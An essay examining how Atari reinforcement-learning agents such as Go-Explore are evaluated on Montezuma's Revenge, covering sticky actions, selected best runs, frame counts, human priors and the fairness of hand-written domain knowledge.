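Most researchers test Atari agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how much researchers' testing methods had come to differ, and released a new version with sticky actions and a choice of game modes.

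With random no-ops, an episode can open in only 31 ways, from zero to 30 idle steps. An agent can still memorise a response to each, though this is harder than memorising one sequence. After the opening, the agent can also rely on timing that no person could repeat.

Sticky actions, which usually have a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, remove that advantage. Suppose a route has ten jumps that must each begin at one exact step. An agent that has learned the timing perfectly will make all ten on time in every game with no-op starts, but in only about 6% of games with sticky actions. To keep its score, it has to find a route that still works when a jump is late, or learn to recover from a late jump.

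The choice of test can reverse a ranking. The backward algorithm's best score of 74,500 is well above the 43,763 of Go-Explore with shrunken images. But with sticky actions, the backward algorithm averaged only 10,000, less than a quarter of Go-Explore's score. The YouTube agent's 58,175 is also higher than Go-Explore's score, but its testers used only no-ops, so the two scores don't show which agent plays better.

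Some agents played the game without any randomness. Fractal Monte Carlo, a planning method that tries out moves in a copy of the emulator before making each one, scored 5,600 points. In his bachelor's thesis, Adrià Garriga Alonso reached 14,900 with a search that restored saved states. He added rules for this game, such as a penalty for opening certain doors, because the search otherwise wasted its keys. Both scores measure how well a method finds a good sequence of actions, so it is fair to compare them with Go-Explore's exploration phase but not with its trained networks.

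To find the best previous score for each game, Ecoffet and colleagues' 2021 paper considered 23 algorithms and variants from seven papers. It excluded results tested only with no-ops and papers that gave only a maximum score. Its chart of the history of Montezuma's Revenge still includes the no-ops results, to show how much effort researchers had put into the game. The chart therefore combines scores from easier and harder tests, while the claim in the text that Go-Explore quadrupled the best previous score is based only on the harder ones.

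On Montezuma's Revenge, the exclusion made no difference to the comparison with general agents. Never Give Up and Agent57, both tested without sticky actions, had scored less than 11,618, the previous best among the scores that counted. But if the stored-route agent's 22,616 had counted, Go-Explore with shrunken images would have scored about twice the previous best instead of four times.

Go-Explore scored 6,954 points on Pitfall, compared with a previous best of zero under the same rule, which counts only tests with sticky actions. Agent57 scored 18,756 without sticky actions. Excluding that result is reasonable, but the claim that "no previous algorithm scored any points" is true only if it is excluded.

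### Averages, best games and selected networks

The 2019 abstract gives Go-Explore's average as over 650,000 points and its maximum as 18 million, and bases its claim of beating the human world record on the maximum. A record is also a best game, so comparing the two is reasonable in principle, but that agent played for more than 28 hours after the researchers removed the time limit. The average under the usual limit was a little over half the record of 1,219,200.

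DQfD's score comes from its best three million steps of training, the YouTube score from its best agent, and the learning curves for FeUdal Networks from the best five of 100 runs. Each choice makes the result look better than a typical run, and readers cannot tell from the score by how much.

Choosing the best of many saved networks has the same effect. Suppose researchers save 50 copies of a network during training, each of which would average 40,000 points over a very long test. If luck typically moves each test result by 2,000 points, the best of the 50 results will be around 44,500. Retesting the chosen copy removes this inflation, and Ecoffet and colleagues did so in 2021 on 1,000 new games.

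Go-Explore's final score is the score of the best copy of the network from each run, not the one at the end of training. This makes sense for an engineer, who would use the best copy, but it makes Go-Explore look more reliable than a method whose developers report the agent's performance when training stopped.

The number of runs matters too. The average of 666,474 comes from five networks and has a 95% confidence interval from 461,016 to 915,557. The interval for the version that uses shrunken images is 36,718 to 50,196. The gap between the two versions is much too large to be luck, but the ratio of 15 is uncertain. The stored-route agent's average comes from only three runs.

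Scores can also change as researchers copy them from paper to paper. Ecoffet and colleagues list 1,127 points for pseudo-counts with A3C, about eight times the 142 that Choi and colleagues give. They list 41,098 for the YouTube method, whose own paper reports 58,175. They also give 2,643.5 points to both IMPALA and an older agent called Reactor, although Aytar and colleagues' IMPALA agent never earned a point without a video. The identical figures may be a copying mistake. These discrepancies don't affect a comparison between 400 points and 40,000, but they make a lead of a few hundred points meaningless.

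### What a frame count leaves out

Go-Explore's frame counts are low partly because they leave out the play it would have needed to get back to each saved state it restored. Ecoffet and colleagues estimated how many frames the version with rooms, keys and levels would have used if it had replayed each route from the start.

| Level finished | Frames with saved states | Frames with replay | Ratio |
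|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 |
| 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 |
| 10, in 38% of runs | 561 million | 139 billion | 248 |

Restoring saved states avoids more frames on later levels because those levels are further from the start. Ten searches to the end of level 3, enough to train one network, would have taken about 120 billion frames with replay. Frame counts from runs with saved states therefore leave out a large amount of play. The version without saved states learned to play its way back instead of replaying whole routes, and it used 12 billion frames in total.

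The frames that Go-Explore skips by restoring saved states matter only to someone who can't restore them. Loading a state takes very little computation, so for a problem with a good simulator, computing time is a better measure than frames. The search for the end of level 3 took less than seven hours on one machine, while the backward algorithm needed 128 graphics processors for two weeks.

Most frame counts, including Go-Explore's, also leave out failed attempts and tuning. They may therefore overstate how much experience a method with fixed settings for all games needed on this game, compared with methods tuned on it.

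### Points and progress

A higher score doesn't always mean that an agent got further, even before the levels start to repeat. The human recording used for the backward algorithm outscored every recording used to train Go-Explore's best networks in 2019, but only Go-Explore's recordings finished level 3.

Ending every game after level 3 would stop agents from earning points by repetition, but it wouldn't make the score a good measure of exploration. The recordings Go-Explore made using information about rooms, keys and levels, when cut off after level 3, scored about as much as the networks trained on shrunken images, which usually did not finish level 2. A capped score wouldn't show that only the first version had explored the whole game.

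Rooms and levels are better measures, provided that rooms in repeated levels are counted only once, but few papers report them. Ecoffet and colleagues thought the 22 rooms their image version found in Pitfall were probably a record, but they could not be sure because other researchers had rarely published a count.

The Go-Explore paper found a good way to compare its own two versions. It counted how many hand-written cells were covered by the situations that the image version had reached. Comparing the sizes of the archives would not have worked, because 1,000 cells made from shrunken images may cover a different amount of the game from 1,000 hand-written ones. The image version had no access to the hand-written cells during its search. Other researchers could apply the same count to any agent, including one without an archive, without giving the agent any extra knowledge.

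### The human line

Most charts also have a line for human performance. People who play Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already know that keys open doors, ladders are for climbing and skulls signal danger, while a network such as DQN starts without any of this knowledge.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on such knowledge, which psychologists call priors. They made versions of a sample game that each hid a different kind of visual information, then compared how fast people solved them to see how much each kind helps, much as researchers remove parts of an algorithm to find out what each contributes.

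Removing some of this knowledge raised the time people needed from two minutes to more than 20. They had lost clues about what was worth trying, although the rules were no more complicated. Dubey and colleagues found that very general priors were critical, such as expecting objects to matter and things that look alike to behave alike.

The human baseline is a poor measure of how well an agent learns, because a person who reaches 4,753 points after a short time with the game has also had years of experience with objects, pictures and probably other games. It still works as a measure of how well a trained agent plays compared with the average human, however long the agent took to learn.

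The experiment also gives some support to Kulkarni and colleagues' view that an agent may fairly start with the idea of an object, since people evidently do. But the experiment does not justify everything a designer might supply. A new player expects objects to matter without being told which six objects in the first room are worth reaching or which room ends the level.

The result is limited evidence about Montezuma's Revenge because Dubey and colleagues measured how quickly people solved a different game, not how many points they scored in this one. A tenfold slowdown for people doesn't mean that an agent with the same priors would learn ten times as fast. The agent would need some way to use those priors. GPT-4o, for example, recognised the key but could not reach it.

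### Is hand-written knowledge legitimate?

One side of this dispute argues that a person who tells the agent to keep track of rooms, keys and levels has solved a central part of the problem. Machado and colleagues describe the challenge of the Arcade Learning Environment as building agents with general competency across dozens of games. Researchers study Montezuma's Revenge as a stand-in for problems in which success is rare and nobody can say in advance which details matter. When Go-Explore's developers announced it in 2018, one critic complained online that the hand-written features had turned the game into a grid world, a simple maze that older methods could already handle.

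On this view, even knowledge that is easy to supply spoils the test. A program that reads the inventory may take only an afternoon to write, but the result is then weak evidence of how the method would perform on a problem for which no such program exists. Parts of Go-Explore's programs had to be rewritten for Pitfall, which supports this point.

On the other side, Ecoffet and colleagues count the ability to use human knowledge as an asset in an algorithm. Engineers who want a robot to put a cup in a cupboard know that the positions of the cup, the gripper and the door matter, and it would be odd to hide this from the robot. Earlier researchers had already extracted similar information from cameras on real robots, so using it does not require a simulator.

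Engineers often deal with rare rewards by adding rewards for partial progress, which also takes knowledge and can go wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine. It may walk into a dead end near the machine and stay there, because the way out leads further from the machine. Hand-written cells carry less of this risk. They influence where Go-Explore searches but don't change the definition of success, so a poor choice of cells is more likely to waste time than to teach the robot the wrong task.

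Neither side claims that the agent with hand-written cells discovered for itself that keys matter, and both could accept separate results with and without those cells. They disagree about what the higher score is evidence of. It should carry little weight as evidence of general ability, because the same cells would be useless in most other games. The score could still be impressive evidence that an algorithm makes good use of knowledge, but only when compared with the score of a rival that received the same knowledge.

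The largest claim Ecoffet and colleagues make in their 2021 paper is that Go-Explore with domain knowledge beat the previous best score by a factor of 150, but they don't compare it with a rival given the same knowledge. The previous best, 11,618, came from an agent that had to learn its own location and had no record of keys or levels. Their robot experiment was fairer in this respect, because the count-based agent used the same hand-written cells as Go-Explore.

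A parallel dispute concerns training without randomness. In the online discussion of the 2018 announcement, Garriga Alonso argued that the game had always been easier for programs that could reset the emulator. Sherjil Ozair, another critic, did not accept that Go-Explore could train a network to return to its cells instead of resetting. He argued that a newly found cell has been reached perhaps once, so the network has almost nothing to learn from, and that Go-Explore's developers had to show that the amount of training would stay manageable. The developers replied that most practical training takes place in simulators, and that earlier planning algorithms had scored far less even with full use of the emulator. The 2021 result largely met Ozair's objection, because the agent scored 97,728 points while playing its way back to cells under sticky actions throughout. It still had hand-written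 cells, so the result doesn't show that shrunken images would work without saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a case in which deterministic training would fail. A robot that must cross a busy road could find a lucky gap in one fixed pattern of traffic and save that route because it is shorter than the one over a bridge. Later training could not make that crossing safe when the traffic changes.

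### What a fair test would hold fixed

Researchers would need at least four agents to separate the effect of human knowledge from that of the algorithm. Two would use Go-Explore's archive, one with cells made from shrunken images and one with the hand-written cells. The other two would earn a count bonus for reaching new cells, one with each kind of cell. Comparing agents with the same algorithm would show the effect of the knowledge, and comparing agents with the same cells would show the effect of the algorithm. The published results cover only part of this design. No count-based agent has played Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore's full set of facts about rooms, keys and levels.

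Saved states would have to be available to all four agents or to none. A count-based agent could use them by starting some of its games from rarely visited places. Running the experiment both ways would double the agents to eight, and would show whether the archive is useful mainly because Go-Explore can jump straight back to a cell.

Each agent should have the same budget of frames, including any used for tuning, and the same computing time where saved states make frame counts misleading. Researchers should choose the settings on other games, or at least give every agent an equally large search for settings on this one. When they change the cells, they should keep the rule for choosing cells the same. Otherwise, they could add a bonus for holding keys along with the hand-written cells and mistake its effect for that of the cells.

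All tests should use sticky actions and random no-ops, with the same time limit and rule about lives. Before training, the researchers should decide how many runs to make and which saved network to test, and they should then report every run. Besides the average score, they should give the share of games in which the agent finishes each of the first three levels and the number of different rooms it visits. Counting the hand-written cells each agent reached, after the fact, would give a common measure of exploration.

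Such an experiment would need 480 billion frames, or more than 250 years of play at normal speed, if eight agents each had five runs of 12 billion frames, the number Go-Explore used without saved states. Stopping at the end of level 3 would reduce the total somewhat, and the later levels have almost nothing new to explore.
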